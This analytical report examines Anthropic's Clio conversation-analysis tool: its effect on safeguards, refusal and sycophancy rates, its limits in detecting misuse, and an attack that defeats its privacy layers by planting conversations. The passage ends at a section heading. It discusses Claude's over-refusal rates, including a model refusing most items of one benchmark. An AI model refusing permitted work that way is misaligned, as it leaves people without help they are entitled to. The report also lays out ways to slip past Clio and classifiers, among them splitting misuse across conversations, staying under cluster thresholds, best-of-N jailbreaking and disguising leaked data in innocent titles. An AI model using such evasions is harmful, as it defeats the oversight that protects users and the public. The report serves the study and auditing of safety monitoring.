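In the 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, Anthropic let the researchers see most of the clusters that described misuse, but it edited or removed those that described how users had got round its safeguards. Anthropic reports that this affected 1.9% of the clusters it reviewed for Stanford, 3.33% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. The edited or removed clusters would be especially useful for repairing safeguards. For example, if a cluster described users hiding forbidden requests inside translation exercises, an engineer would know what to test next.

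Passing a cluster to the Safeguards team doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, and Anthropic hasn't reported what the team did with the clusters from the pilot. Even yearly totals of how many clusters were passed on, how many were investigated and how many led to a change in a safeguard would help, and an abuser would learn almost nothing from them.

### Classifiers and monitoring

The abstract of the 2024 paper lists "improving our existing monitoring systems" among the things Anthropic does with Clio. Tamkin and colleagues are more careful when they discuss the classifiers in detail, writing that understanding the false positives "can be useful" and that the insights "can be used to continually improve safety classifiers". They don't name a classifier that changed, or give a date or a new error rate.

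Timing probably explains some of this caution. The paper appeared about four weeks after the last conversations in the sample, which left very little time to retrain a classifier, check that it hadn't become worse at something else, deploy it and measure the result. The missing figures therefore don't suggest that Anthropic ignored the findings.

Anthropic could have measured the effect of any later fix to the classifier without using private data. Staff could run 1,000 invented CVs through the old and new classifiers and publish how often each one flagged them. They would also need to test messages from people tracking someone, because a classifier that ignored all personal details would stop flagging CVs but would also miss stalkers.

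Tamkin and colleagues are more definite about the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. They write that the safety team had already used Clio's results to refine its safety measures. They don't say which measures, so the change could have been a new classifier, a different instruction to Claude or a lower threshold for sending cases to a reviewer.

Anthropic may have used Clio's results to test Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 before release. According to the models' *System Card* (2025), the report Anthropic published with them on its tests and findings, staff tested whether the models would carry out harmful tasks on a computer. They used both human-written scenarios and modified versions of real cases found through Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic had monitored computer use with both Clio and hierarchical summarization, so some of these cases may have come from Clio.

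Field's December 2025 article in The Verge gives the fullest account of what happened after the paper. Field reports that the research led Anthropic to step up its detection of "coordinated misuse" at the level of individual conversations, and to work out how to monitor for problems it couldn't yet name. McCain said that after publishing the paper, Anthropic made Clio an "important part of our safety monitoring stack".

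The statement about individual conversations is puzzling because Tamkin and colleagues had described coordinated misuse as invisible at that level. Anthropic may have found a way to apply what it learned from groups of accounts to single conversations. For example, after removing the role-play network, investigators could have had a classifier check every new conversation for the network's prompt structure. Or the article may have conflated two separate points about the paper. Field doesn't give enough technical detail to show which explanation is right.

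McCain's statement is clearer, but it concerns Clio's own role. It means that Anthropic came to rely on Clio as one of its safeguards, which is a change in monitoring even if no classifier improved. The change would be easier to judge if Anthropic said how often it runs Clio for safety and on how much of its traffic. McCain's word "important" could describe a daily search of most conversations or an occasional search when staff are worried about something.

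Field's account relies on interviews with the team that built Clio. Anthropic's public relations staff stayed with Field throughout the office visit, and the team's work needs the company's approval. The interviewees were well placed to know how colleagues used their tool, but they had an interest in its success.

Most of the team said in front of a reporter that they wanted Anthropic to make more use of their research, particularly to improve its models and products such as the Claude chatbot and Claude Code. Ganguli met the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, every month, and they often discussed how the team could have more effect on the product. The team would have had less reason to complain if its findings were already changing the models regularly. But the complaint was about models and products, so it doesn't contradict McCain's claim about safety monitoring.

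Even if Anthropic published falling error rates, Clio wouldn't necessarily be the cause. In the February 2025 *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic wrote that it was speeding up work on targeted classifiers and monitoring because of what it had seen in tests of the model, including tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier built for those reasons might also make fewer mistakes on CVs or Dungeons & Dragons than the one it replaced.

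### The Usage Policy

Clio's results could also lead Anthropic to change its Usage Policy. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio had helped Anthropic find abuse, watch for unexpected harms and check classifiers, but none of these is a policy change. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, Anthropic writes that it regularly reviews and updates the policy to guard against harmful uses, but it doesn't explain what evidence it considers.

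Campaigning is where Clio seems most likely to have had an effect. Anthropic banned it in 2024 but by April 2026 expected Claude to help with legitimate campaign content. Clio's 2024 clusters would have been a good argument for relaxing the ban, since it was mainly stopping ordinary campaign work.

But Anthropic could have reached the same decision without Clio. Customers may have complained, or staff may have decided that a model that helps businesses write advertisements should also help candidates write leaflets. The clusters could even have supported the opposite conclusion, because they showed people breaking the rule. They came before the decision and so could have influenced it, but nothing Anthropic has said about campaigning shows that they did.

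C# Corner's retelling of Anthropic's August 2025 post links Clio to safety improvements in general. These could include policy changes, but the retelling doesn't mention any.

Policy is unusual among the four kinds of change because outsiders can see what changed by comparing dated versions of the Usage Policy, which they can't do with Anthropic's classifiers. The reason for a policy change is harder to establish. That would take a note from Anthropic citing its usage data, or an account from someone involved in the decision.

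### Training Claude to refuse less

In December 2024, a member of the Clio team explained in a video interview how staff could find subjects that Claude refused too often and create training data about them. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Anthropic's internal tests with many harmful and borderline requests, the model made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor in its standard mode, and 31% fewer when it reasoned at length before answering.

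To decide which refusals were unnecessary, Anthropic also had a different model write several answers that were as helpful as possible. If at least one helped the user without breaking Anthropic's rules for responses, a refusal by Claude counted as unnecessary. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks which Minecraft buildings would cause the most casualties if destroyed. Claude can give a useful answer by discussing the game's villagers, so it doesn't need to refuse on the grounds that it doesn't give advice on hurting others, even in video games.

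Anthropic attributes an important part of the improvement to training on pairs of responses. Staff generated prompts on topics ranging from harmless to harmful and had Claude write several responses to each. Automated classifiers scored the responses for refusal, rule-breaking and helpfulness, and Anthropic then paired them. If either response in a pair broke the rules, the training favoured the one that broke them less. Otherwise it favoured the more helpful one.

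This resembles the method from the interview, since both use invented prompts to correct Claude's behaviour on chosen topics. Clio could have supplied the topics, but so could user complaints, public collections of harmless questions that models tend to refuse, or staff experience. Anthropic doesn't mention Clio when it explains the reduction, and the resemblance alone is weak evidence that Clio contributed.

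Refusals fell again with the next models. In May 2025, Anthropic tested its models on tens of thousands of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, such as how to store ammunition safely at home:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Equivalent per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.45% | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.23% | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.07% | 7 |

This is a proper before-and-after comparison, but Anthropic doesn't attribute the decline to Clio or to anything else. The initial rates were also so low that the test left little room for improvement. If Clio had helped Anthropic fix refusals in a narrow field that the test prompts didn't cover, these figures wouldn't show it.

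The test also measures the model rather than the classifiers around it. The errors Tamkin and colleagues named in 2024 were all classifier errors, and a system that blocked every CV before Claude saw it could still get a perfect score on the test. In 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on subjects related to its Usage Policy. Yet Fable 5 refused most of the items in *GlobeBench*, and the stated reason was almost always a restriction on cyber content. Refusal rates in system cards are therefore poor evidence about whether Anthropic fixed the errors that Clio found.

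### Training Claude to flatter less

The best evidence that Clio affected training concerns sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, published on April 30, 2026, describes what staff learned from users' conversations and what they did about it. The post refers to Clio only as Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis tool, so a search for the name "Clio" would miss it.

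Staff sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, people wanted advice about what to do in their own lives. Claude sorted these conversations by subject and judged whether the advice was sycophantic, such as agreeing that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side.

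Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because many more people asked about them. Relationships accounted for 12% of the advice conversations, or about 4,500. Claude was sycophantic in about 1,100 of these, roughly a third of all the sycophantic conversations in the sample.

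Anthropic then looked for the causes. People challenged Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people challenged it and 9% of those where they didn't. It also usually had only one side of the story.

The challenges can explain very little of the difference between subjects. If they had the same effect everywhere, the sycophancy rate would be 18% in the 21% of relationship conversations that included a challenge and 9% in the rest, or about 11% overall. The actual rate was 25%. Hearing one side of a painful dispute may matter much more, or challenges may have a stronger effect when the subject is a relationship.

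To create training data, Anthropic staff identified how people got sycophantic answers from Claude, such as by criticising its first assessment or giving large amounts of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to construct invented conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well the responses followed Anthropic's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave. Anthropic used this material in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

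For the before-and-after test, staff used real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, choosing ones where earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave the new model part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, then graded what it wrote next. This test is hard because Claude tries to stay consistent with what it has already said. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved on other subjects.

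Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between models. Claude also improved on other subjects, which makes the data's effect harder to judge. Claude may have learned a general lesson from the invented conversations about relationships, as Anthropic suggests, or an unrelated change could have made the new model more candid about everything. To find out, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the new data and one without. That would be expensive for its largest models but could be practical for a small one.

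The choice of test conversations could also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two models are each sycophantic in 20 of 100 conversations, but not the same 20. Testing both only on the conversations where the older model failed would make the newer one look better, even though they are equally sycophantic overall. Anthropic chose conversations in which "prior generations" of models had been sycophantic, and doesn't say whether those models included Opus 4.6. If so, some of the apparent halving could come from this selection.

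It's also unlikely that the training waited for the post's final figures, because the sample extended into April and Anthropic had trained and tested both models and published the results by the end of that month. Staff probably relied on earlier results from the same kind of analysis, but Anthropic doesn't explain the order of events.

None of this weakens the claim that usage data influenced the training. Anthropic names the models, explains why it chose relationships and describes how it made the training data. It was already measuring sycophancy, and the analysis showed where the problem was concentrated. Staff could not have learned this from invented test questions, which don't show how often real people ask for each kind of advice.

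Outsiders can also partly check the result. Researchers with access to both Opus models could write their own one-sided accounts of quarrels, challenge each model's first answer and count how often it changes its answer to agree. That could show whether Opus 4.7 is less sycophantic than Opus 4.6, but not why.

### New tests for new models

Anthropic writes on its current page about the Societal Impacts team that it turns the team's findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. The work on relationship advice is an example of a change in behaviour. Clio has also contributed to evaluations, mainly in research on model welfare, the question of whether an AI system could have experiences that matter morally.

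Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used Clio to analyze 250,000 transcripts from early tests of the model with real users. Anthropic found signs of distress from Claude in 1,382 conversations (0.55%) and signs of extreme happiness in 1,787 (0.71%). Repeated requests for harmful or graphic content were the most common cause of the apparent distress. Anthropic considers it unknown how such expressions relate to any real experience. At the time, it was considering letting Claude end some persistently abusive conversations, partly because of such evidence.

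Clio had a larger part in tests of Claude Mythos Preview, according to a third-party index of that model's system card. Anthropic used 3,600 tasks to study which ones the model preferred, and clusters of real use informed 3,170 of them (88%). Tamkin and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that patterns from real use would help Anthropic design later tests. This study is an example, though it concerned the model's preferences, while the 2024 paper was mostly about misuse and classifier errors.

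### The claims compared

| Change | Who links it to Clio | Before-and-after measure | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans of three networks of accounts | Tamkin and colleagues, December 2024 | None | Nothing |
| Refined safeguards for computer use | Tamkin and colleagues, December 2024 | None | Nothing, because the safeguards are unnamed |
| Bans in the March 2025 misuse cases | Anthropic, April 2025, jointly with other methods | None | Nothing about Clio's share |
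| Priorities for election work | McCain, quoted by Field, December 2025 | None | Nothing |
| Stronger detection of coordinated abuse | Field, December 2025 | None | Very little |
| Repair of the classifier errors named in 2024 | Nobody; Anthropic says only that the findings can help | None | Whether invented CVs are blocked today, but not silent flags |
| A more relaxed approach to campaigning | Nobody | None | The wording of the policy, but not the reason |
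| Fewer needless refusals | Nobody, for the reductions in the 2025 system cards | Yes | The models' behaviour, but not the cause |
| Less sycophancy about relationships | Anthropic, April 2026 | Yes, about half the earlier rate | The models' behaviour, but not the cause |

### How much could secrecy explain?

Anthropic may have changed much more than it has published. If it announced that a classifier now recognised a particular prompt structure, anyone using that structure would rewrite their prompts. A spammer who knew that Clio had exposed one network through its keyword requests could spread the next network's requests over more subjects. Anthropic applied the same reasoning in the 2026 pilot, when it withheld clusters that described ways around its safeguards, even from researchers it had chosen and trusted.

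Anthropic's continued use of Clio also suggests that staff find it valuable. According to Field, they use it to see how well safeguards and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good responses) are working. But much of the visible growth in its use has been in research on jobs and everyday life, which could have continued even if Clio had stopped contributing to safety.

Anthropic has good reason to keep secret how its detection methods work, but much less reason to withhold results. It could report, for example, that wrong flags on job applications had fallen by two-thirds without explaining what the classifier now looks for. A stalker might then try to present a request as a CV, but Anthropic took a greater risk in 2024 when it disclosed that its classifiers often missed translations of explicit text. McCain told Field he was surprised the company had been so open about where its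 systems were falling short. A later report that it had fixed those faults would have revealed less than the original admission.

The published examples are also selective. Anthropic has described clusters that led to bans and one set of findings that led to new training data, but not the cases in which staff reported a finding and nobody acted. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic acts on most of what Clio finds or only on a few striking cases a year.

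## What can Clio not reveal, and how much of that is due to privacy?

Clio's privacy layers hide some of what it cannot reveal. The rest is missing because Clio detects patterns rather than single events, or because Anthropic never stored the conversations. The privacy layers mostly restrict researchers and the public, while the other limits also affect the Safeguards team.

### What the privacy layers hide

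Suppose 200 nurses ask Claude about the same fault in one make of infusion pump. Under the minimums that Anthropic published in 2025 (500 conversations and 250 accounts), Clio would drop their cluster or merge it with another. If 2,000 nurses asked, Clio would keep the cluster, but readers would learn only that nurses were having trouble with infusion pumps, not which make, because Claude leaves proper nouns out of its summaries.

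Removing the name also changes the grouping, because Clio clusters the summaries, not the conversations. Questions about the faulty pump would be grouped with questions about other manufacturers' pumps, so readers couldn't tell how many people had reported the fault.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy measures may hide important clusters, including discussions of some public figures and organisations. If thousands of people ask about a senator's vote, naming the senator would not identify any of them. But an exception for public figures would be hard to apply, because Claude would have to decide whether it covers a town councillor or a teenager in a widely shared video.

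In a research run, privacy also prevents anyone from checking whether a cluster's title is misleading. A cluster titled "Get past door locks without a key" might consist mainly of questions from locksmiths and people who have locked themselves out.

### A pattern found once in 100,000 conversations

Rare patterns are a harder case, because the privacy layers would remove them but Clio would probably miss them anyway. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran each outside group's study on about 250,000 conversations. If a pattern occurs once in every 100,000 conversations, the expected number in a sample of that size is:

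250,000 × 1/100,000 = 2.5

The actual number varies by chance. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, the sample has about an 8% chance (e^(−2.5)) of containing no examples. The lowest minimum Anthropic has published is 15 conversations, which it used for counts in fixed categories. The sample has about a one in 14 million chance of containing 15 or more examples, so any realistic threshold would remove the pattern.

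A pattern this rare can still involve many people. If users had 100 million conversations with Claude during the period of the study, it would have occurred about 1,000 times.

A safety run has no threshold, so Clio would keep the two or three examples in the sample. But k-means would probably put them in a larger cluster about something similar. If that cluster had 1,000 conversations and two were examples of the pattern, there would be about a 90% chance that neither was among the 50 summaries Claude reads from the cluster before writing its title. Even if Claude read one, its instructions are to write a title that reflects most of the summaries.

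Turning off the threshold makes more difference for groups of intermediate size. The table assumes a minimum of 500 conversations for research runs, and clusters of about 100 conversations for safety runs, which is the average in Tamkin and colleagues' cost estimate:

| How often the pattern occurs | Expected number in 250,000 | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | Dropped or merged | Probably lost in a larger cluster |
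| 1 in 2,000 | 125 | Dropped or merged | Could form its own cluster |
| 1 in 250 | 1,000 | Visible, if enough accounts are involved | Visible |

Staff can also use a larger sample. Analyzing 25 million conversations would raise the expected number of examples of the rarest pattern from 2.5 to 250. It would cost about $12,200 at the 2024 price, which a company of Anthropic's size can afford. But 250 conversations would still be below the minimum of 500 for a research run.

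Staff could also have Claude select conversations about, say, poisons, and cluster only those. An unusual request would then have fewer ordinary ones around it. But staff would already have to suspect a problem with poisons.

### Limits that come from the method

Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". If only one of 100 million conversations included a request to Claude for help growing a dangerous pathogen, a random sample of 250,000 would have a one in 400 chance of containing that conversation. Safety classifiers are better suited to this problem because they check individual conversations as they happen.

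Clio can't establish a user's intent, and privacy isn't the main reason. A thief could consistently claim to be testing an employer's network, so reading the conversations wouldn't necessarily reveal the real purpose. Safeguards staff may be able to learn more from the account's other activity.

Misuse is also harder to find when someone splits it into harmless-looking parts. Suppose a fraudster uses three separate conversations to have Claude design a web page, write a polite payment reminder, and write code that stores what visitors type into a form. Clio would probably put them in clusters about web design, business email and programming. Hierarchical summarization would have a better chance, because it examines one user's activity as a whole.

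If the fraudster gets the code from another company's model, neither company has the full record. Tamkin and colleagues list misuse spread across different models among Clio's fundamental limitations. Removing all of Clio's privacy layers wouldn't help, though the companies could share information about suspicious users.

Clio also reveals little about what happens after a conversation. It might show that people are writing scam letters, but not whether anyone sent them or lost money. When Claude operates a computer or runs code, the transcript may record more, such as whether a login or a payment succeeded. Anthropic would still need other sources, such as victims or investigators, to learn what the user did next.

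Claude may not recognise some of the material in the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues mention sarcasm, slang and recent news. If a fraud scheme became known by a nickname last week, a request that used the nickname might appear harmless in Claude's summary.

For all these reasons, Clio can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Even if Clio recognised every example and found none in 250,000 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 in 100,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 1,200 conversations in 100 million. Clio's errors and abusers' efforts to avoid detection would raise that limit.

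Privacy makes the problem much worse for someone who has only the published clusters. Each cluster must contain at least 500 conversations, so a type of use could appear in 499 conversations in the sample, or about 200 in every 100,000, without having its own cluster. That rate is more than 160 times the limit for staff who could see every example.

### Customers whose conversations Anthropic does not keep

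Some businesses have zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts or Claude's responses after Claude replies. Anthropic still keeps safety classifier results for these customers to enforce its Usage Policy. Staff might therefore see that an account had triggered a classifier 50 times, but Clio would have no text to summarise.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the standard agreement covers eligible features of the API and Claude Code when used with a business's API keys, but not any consumer plan or the ordinary chat products for teams and enterprises. The gap is therefore mostly in programming and in software that businesses build with Claude. It includes requests from attackers who have stolen these businesses' API keys.

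This gap also exists to protect confidential information, but it comes from contracts rather than Clio's privacy layers. It restricts the Safeguards team as much as the public.

Anthropic narrowed the gap on June 9, 2026, when it began requiring businesses to accept 30 days of data retention to use its most capable models. These "Covered Models" include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless when each request is viewed alone.

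Under this rule, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the data stays with the cloud provider.

Many businesses objected to the retention rule, particularly in regulated industries, and TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* described it as unpopular with them. Some of these customers handle privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see them.

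### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's answer, announced on September 1, 2026, was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Customers can store the data needed for monitoring in their own cloud accounts and encrypt it with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate.

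Anthropic said in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including large banks.

For several weeks, until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers it had approved use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. For those customers, it therefore accepted the monitoring gap that it had introduced the June rule to close.

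Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was working on the same problem. It was testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions without giving OpenAI access to customers' prompts. The system sends a narrowly defined warning to OpenAI, whereas Anthropic's system sends its flags to the customer.

EFS opened to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported the next day that the first customers had it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) listed it as available on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform, including the platform's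 version on Amazon Web Services. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. EFS doesn't cover every feature of the API. For instance, Anthropic keeps files uploaded through the Files API until the customer deletes them or they expire.

When the system detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

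Anthropic's announcement mentions neither Clio nor Anthropic Insights, and there is no public evidence that EFS uses the tool. The two have a similar purpose, but a safety run depends on Anthropic's staff being able to read some of the conversations, which they can't do under EFS.

An automated tool like Clio could in principle run on one customer's data. A bank with 50,000 employees might find that useful, but the tool would compare those employees only with one another. Anthropic says its monitoring connects activity across accounts, but doesn't say whether those accounts can belong to different customers. If an attacker used keys stolen from 30 companies, each company might receive a flag about its own part of the attack without learning about the other 29. Anthropic might be able to connect the parts from the companies' reports.

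The arrangement also makes classifier errors harder for Anthropic to find. In 2024, staff used Clio to discover that classifiers were wrongly flagging CVs. Under EFS, they would have to hear about such a problem from customers. Pogorelec also reports that Anthropic doesn't use the monitored data to train its classifiers. The arrangement depends on customers' honesty too, and a company has much less reason to report its own misconduct than to report an intruder who stole its keys.

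### Does privacy restrict the public more than the Safeguards team?

| Limit | Cause | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups | Privacy thresholds | Hidden | Visible if they form their own cluster |
| Names of people and organisations | Privacy rules for summaries | Hidden | Apparently missing from clusters, but staff can read conversations |
| Misleading titles | No access to conversations | Nobody can check | Staff can check |
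| Very rare patterns and single acts | Sampling and clustering, as well as thresholds | Missed | Usually missed |
| Intent, split misuse and effects outside the chat | Method | Missed | Often missed, though account records can help |
| Customers with zero data retention | Contracts | Missing | Missing |

The answer is yes for Clio's own privacy layers. Removing those layers would do little to reduce the limits in the last three rows, which affect both groups.

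Names are a partial exception, because leaving them out can also hinder a safety run. Suppose 300 accounts ask Claude for false stories about the same mayor. If the summaries leave out the mayor's name, Clio may scatter the requests among other clusters about political writing, and nobody may notice their shared target. Staff who already suspected a campaign could search for the name before running Clio, but otherwise they would have to notice the pattern while reading conversations for some other reason.

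The published clusters are therefore very weak evidence that a kind of misuse is rare. Safety runs could provide better evidence, but privacy prevents Anthropic from publishing their full results.

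## Do the privacy protections hold, and can outsiders check Anthropic's account?

Outside researchers have defeated Clio's privacy layers, but only by planting conversations in the data of a laboratory copy. The same attack on Anthropic's real system would be much harder. Since August 2026, outsiders have also been able to examine some of Clio's output about how people use Claude, but they can learn very little from it about Anthropic's safeguards.

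### Why Clio has no mathematical guarantee

K-anonymity is a rule for tables of personal data. Suppose a hospital publishes each patient's age group, postcode area and diagnosis. If k is 5, at least five patients must share every combination of age group and postcode area in the table, so nobody can pick out a neighbour's row. The rule has known weaknesses. If all five patients have the same diagnosis, the neighbour's diagnosis is obvious. And someone who can add four invented patients with the same age group and postcode area as a real one knows that the fifth is real.

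Clio's aggregation thresholds resemble this rule, and *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Clio's protection as loosely based on it. But a conversation has no fixed columns, and any phrase in it might identify someone. The conversations in a cluster are also similar rather than identical, so a description could include a detail from only one of them.

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces the results. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that are the same except that one contains an extra conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E:

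Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

In words, adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance, δ. Suppose δ is zero and a result has a 10% chance without a particular user's conversation. If ε is 0.1, its chance with the conversation is at most about 11%, so anyone who sees the result learns almost nothing about that user. If ε is 1, the limit is about 27%. If ε is 5, the multiplier is 148, so the bound rules out very little.

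Free text makes this hard to achieve. Suppose only one conversation in a sample mentions a trout farm in a particular village. Without that conversation, the chance that the farm appears in a cluster's description is practically zero. With it, the inequality limits the chance to e^ε × 0 + δ, or simply δ, which is typically 1 in 100,000. Anthropic would have to prove that Claude almost never copies such a detail into a description, however the user phrased it, and nobody knows how to prove that about a language model. Tamkin and colleagues therefore relied on layers of privacy protection that they tested.

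### What a guarantee costs

Liu and colleagues at Google avoided this problem by keeping the conversations away from the model that describes the clusters. Their system, Urania, finds cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds noise. It then adds noise to each cluster's size and drops the clusters that look too small. A model reads summaries of some of the conversations in each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords per summary from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and gives only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the cluster's title. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on any model recognising private information.

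The titles are worse, though. In one test conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. A simplified copy of Clio put this under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list.

Liu and colleagues also measured how many of the simplified copy's topics Urania found at different levels of privacy. The totals here add up the ε that each step uses:

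| Total ε (lower is more private) | Topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 17 | 72% |
| No noise | 91% |

The setting that kept most of the topics has an ε of 17, which makes e^ε about 24 million, so its mathematical guarantee is very weak. The guarantee also applies to single conversations rather than people, so someone who discussed an illness in 30 conversations would have weaker protection.

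A larger project at Google had better results. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people had Google's Gemini make or edit images. The total ε was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%. They still got some specific titles, such as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing".

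It probably helped that Google drew the sample at random from a much larger pool, so any given conversation was unlikely to be in it, and that the researchers settled for about 800 clusters, where Clio can produce many thousands. The noise still kept them from precisely comparing the words people used for different purposes.

Another approach is to decide on the questions in advance. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, built a system that sorts conversations into categories chosen to answer a given list of questions, then releases an artificial table with similar statistics. An AI model answered 53% to 63% of factual questions about WildChat correctly using only SHIP's output, and 6% to 7% using only Urania's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured SHIP because they had designed SHIP for this task. SHIP would be less useful for finding misuse that nobody had thought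 to ask about, which is what Anthropic built Clio to do.

Safety runs have to identify accounts, so differential privacy could only suit published research. There, Anthropic could at least add noise to the counts in fixed categories, which avoid the difficulty with free text. This would also address a problem Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 appendix. If it reports that 70 of the 100 conversations in a cluster show low frustration and 29 show medium, readers can work out that the last one shows high frustration, even though Anthropic suppressed that figure. The company doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it exposes an identifiable person, group or organisation.

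### An attack with planted conversations

Annamalai and colleagues rebuilt Clio from its published prompts to see whether an outsider could learn a particular person's illness from the clusters. They had Claude write 100 conversations about invented patients, each with one of 47 illnesses, and hid each conversation among 1,000 real ones from WildChat.

The attacker in this experiment knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, as a friend or colleague might. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses, how large a cluster must be and which illnesses are possible. The attacker can see the finished clusters, open accounts and plant conversations in the sample.

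The attacker adds invented conversations to the data Clio analyzes. If a cluster needs 50 conversations and the attacker wrote 49 of them, it passes the threshold with only one conversation from a real user. The planted conversations also interfere with the models' instructions to leave out private details.

When the clusters revealed nothing, the attacker could decline to answer. The table shows how often the attacker did answer. Nearly all these answers were right:

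| Models running the copy | Symptoms known | Conversations in the sample | Targets for whom the attacker had an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1 | 1,000 | 65% |
| LLaMA | 1 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Gemma | 1 | 1,000 | 19% |
| Claude | 1 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Claude | 5 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Claude | 5 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Claude | 5 | 100,000 | 2% |

The 65% that Annamalai and colleagues report in their abstract comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models. Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, and on Claude models the figure was 17%. Even this setup differed from the 2024 one, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the researchers used the newer Sonnet 4.5 instead.

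As a baseline, the researchers had Claude guess each illness from the patient's age, gender and one symptom, without seeing any clusters. It was right 22% of the time. The 17% is still a serious leak because the attacker, unlike someone guessing, knew which answers to trust.

However, the claim of near-perfect precision is based on very few answers. All 17 answers on the Claude models were correct, which is consistent with a true precision as low as about 84%. With 100,000 conversations, the attacker gave only two answers.

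Clio's automated privacy auditor passed all 163 clusters that revealed a target's illness across the four families of models, and gave more than half of them the top score of 5. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that ages, genders and illnesses are common. This is a reasonable way to apply its scale, which measures how easily a stranger could identify someone from the text, but it doesn't protect people whose identity the attacker already knows.

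Anthropic could object that Clio prompts Claude to remove names, addresses and similar details, not illnesses. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Tamkin and colleagues had promised much broader privacy. They also tried the attack on secret API keys, which are plainly private, and recovered 56 of 100 from a copy of Clio that ran on Claude models. But in every target conversation in that test, the user insisted that the key appear exactly as written. Real users would rarely do this, and it probably made the attack easier.

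Human reviewers might notice a strange cluster that the auditor had approved, so the researchers tried a version of the attack that disguised the leaked illness in an innocent-looking title. On the Claude models, the disguised version produced an answer for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised version. The researchers didn't test whether human reviewers would miss the disguised clusters.

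Urania resisted the attack better than Clio. Even with ε at 25, a very weak privacy setting, only 48% of the attacker's answers were right on Claude models, compared with 100% for Clio. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both the attack paper and the Urania paper, so it would be useful for a group with no stake in either system to repeat the test.

Anthropic says on its help page that testing has validated that Clio's research outputs "contain no identifiable private information". Its published 2024 tests support a narrower claim, because they measured leaks from ordinary conversations in which nobody was trying to cause one.

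### Would the attack work on the real Clio?

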